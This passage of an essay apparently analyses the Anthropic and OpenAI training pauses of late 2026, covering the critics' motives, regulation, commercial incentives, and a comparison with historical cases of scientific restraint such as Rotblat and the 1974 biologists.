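On 30 November, Amodei announced the first actual delay at Anthropic. The company had postponed its next main model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects, which continued, would make up for some of the lost time.

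Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it to improve later models' abilities. If it trained such a model every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 8%. The six-week delay is about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger, and it applies to only one company. He still regards stopping AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable". He has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January, so its decision then will be better evidence of its priorities than the announcement was.

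Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raising that limit as companies prove that their safeguards work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they complained the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. Amodei wants Congress to create a regulator that could forbid a dangerous release. According to UA.News, OpenAI has not explained what governments should do to a company that breaks the rules.

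### Whether the call was self-serving or bound to fail

Sceptics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The suspicion grew in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. Afterwards one of the company's main lobbyists promised changes, including on whether federal rules would override state ones. In November Amodei argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

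In reply to the general charge, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, and that businesses lose influence when an issue becomes politically important, as AI has. Amodei also wants the new rules to cover only companies at or near the front of the field, though he hasn't said where the line should be. A start-up with no hope of training a leading model would have little to fear from these rules, but one that was catching up might have a great deal to fear.

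A slowdown could also save the companies money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, pointed out that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and investors may welcome a break from the spending. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, but a broker also recommended them and they joined a stock market index that day, so we can't tell what investors thought of the delay. Pacing has had some commercial downside, since it unsettled some of the companies that depend on these models, as Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

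The people who oppose a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the idea, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to AI companies if they slowed down.

The objection that a voluntary slowdown will fail is harder to answer. Each company can resume whenever it likes, as OpenAI did after 11 days. American competition law may also forbid rivals to agree on a slower pace, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei accepts much of this. He says that only a law can make every company comply, and he had conceded in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would need government help. His plan therefore depends mainly on whether Congress acts, and his own restraint can influence that only a little.

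### Motive, evidence, cost and rivals

People who felt the same responsibility often made different choices, which suggests that motive alone is not enough to produce restraint. Szilard stayed in the bomb project after Rotblat had left, and Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic when Coxon resigned. Other explanations are that people stop when they have seen the harm, have little to lose by stopping, or expect their rivals to stop too. The table compares the cases on these points.

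| Case | Had the technology visibly done harm? | Cost of stopping | Had rivals stopped? | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | No | High for him | Germany had | One scientist's work |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Yes, as the atomic bomb | Disputed | No | Nothing |
| Berg, 1971 | No | Low | No | One experiment |
| Biologists, 1974 | No | Fairly low | Yes, by agreement | Two kinds of experiment, for about seven months |
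| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes, on a small scale | Moderate | No | Its most advanced training, for 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, mainly at OpenAI | Moderate so far | No | One stage of training, for at least six weeks |

Visible harm clearly helped bring about the pauses in AI, since OpenAI paused after incidents and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack. But the biologists stopped without any visible harm, and such harm doesn't reliably lead to restraint. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States built a weapon hundreds of times more powerful.

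The idea that people stop when they have little to lose fits the biologists well, and it may explain why the AI companies chose short and partial pauses. Rotblat and Coxon are evidence against it, because both gave up a good deal, but they were deciding only for themselves. No founder in these cases accepted a loss that threatened the project's survival.

The atomic bomb is the best evidence that the absence of a rival isn't enough to make people stop. Work continued at full speed after Germany had dropped out of the race, partly because the builders had found other reasons for it. A brief pause doesn't require a promise from competitors, since Berg, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused without one. Such a promise probably matters more for a long pause. Berg's postponement did not slow the field, but the 1974 agreement did. It held because there were few laboratories, they knew one another, and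 most depended on the same public funders. AI companies have more money at stake and less reason to trust each other.

Motive still explains who acts first, which the other conditions do not. Many scientists knew that Germany had no bomb, but Rotblat is the only one known to have left for that reason. Pollack had no authority over Berg and nothing to gain from phoning him. Whether a whole project then stops seems to depend more on who controls it and what they would lose by stopping.
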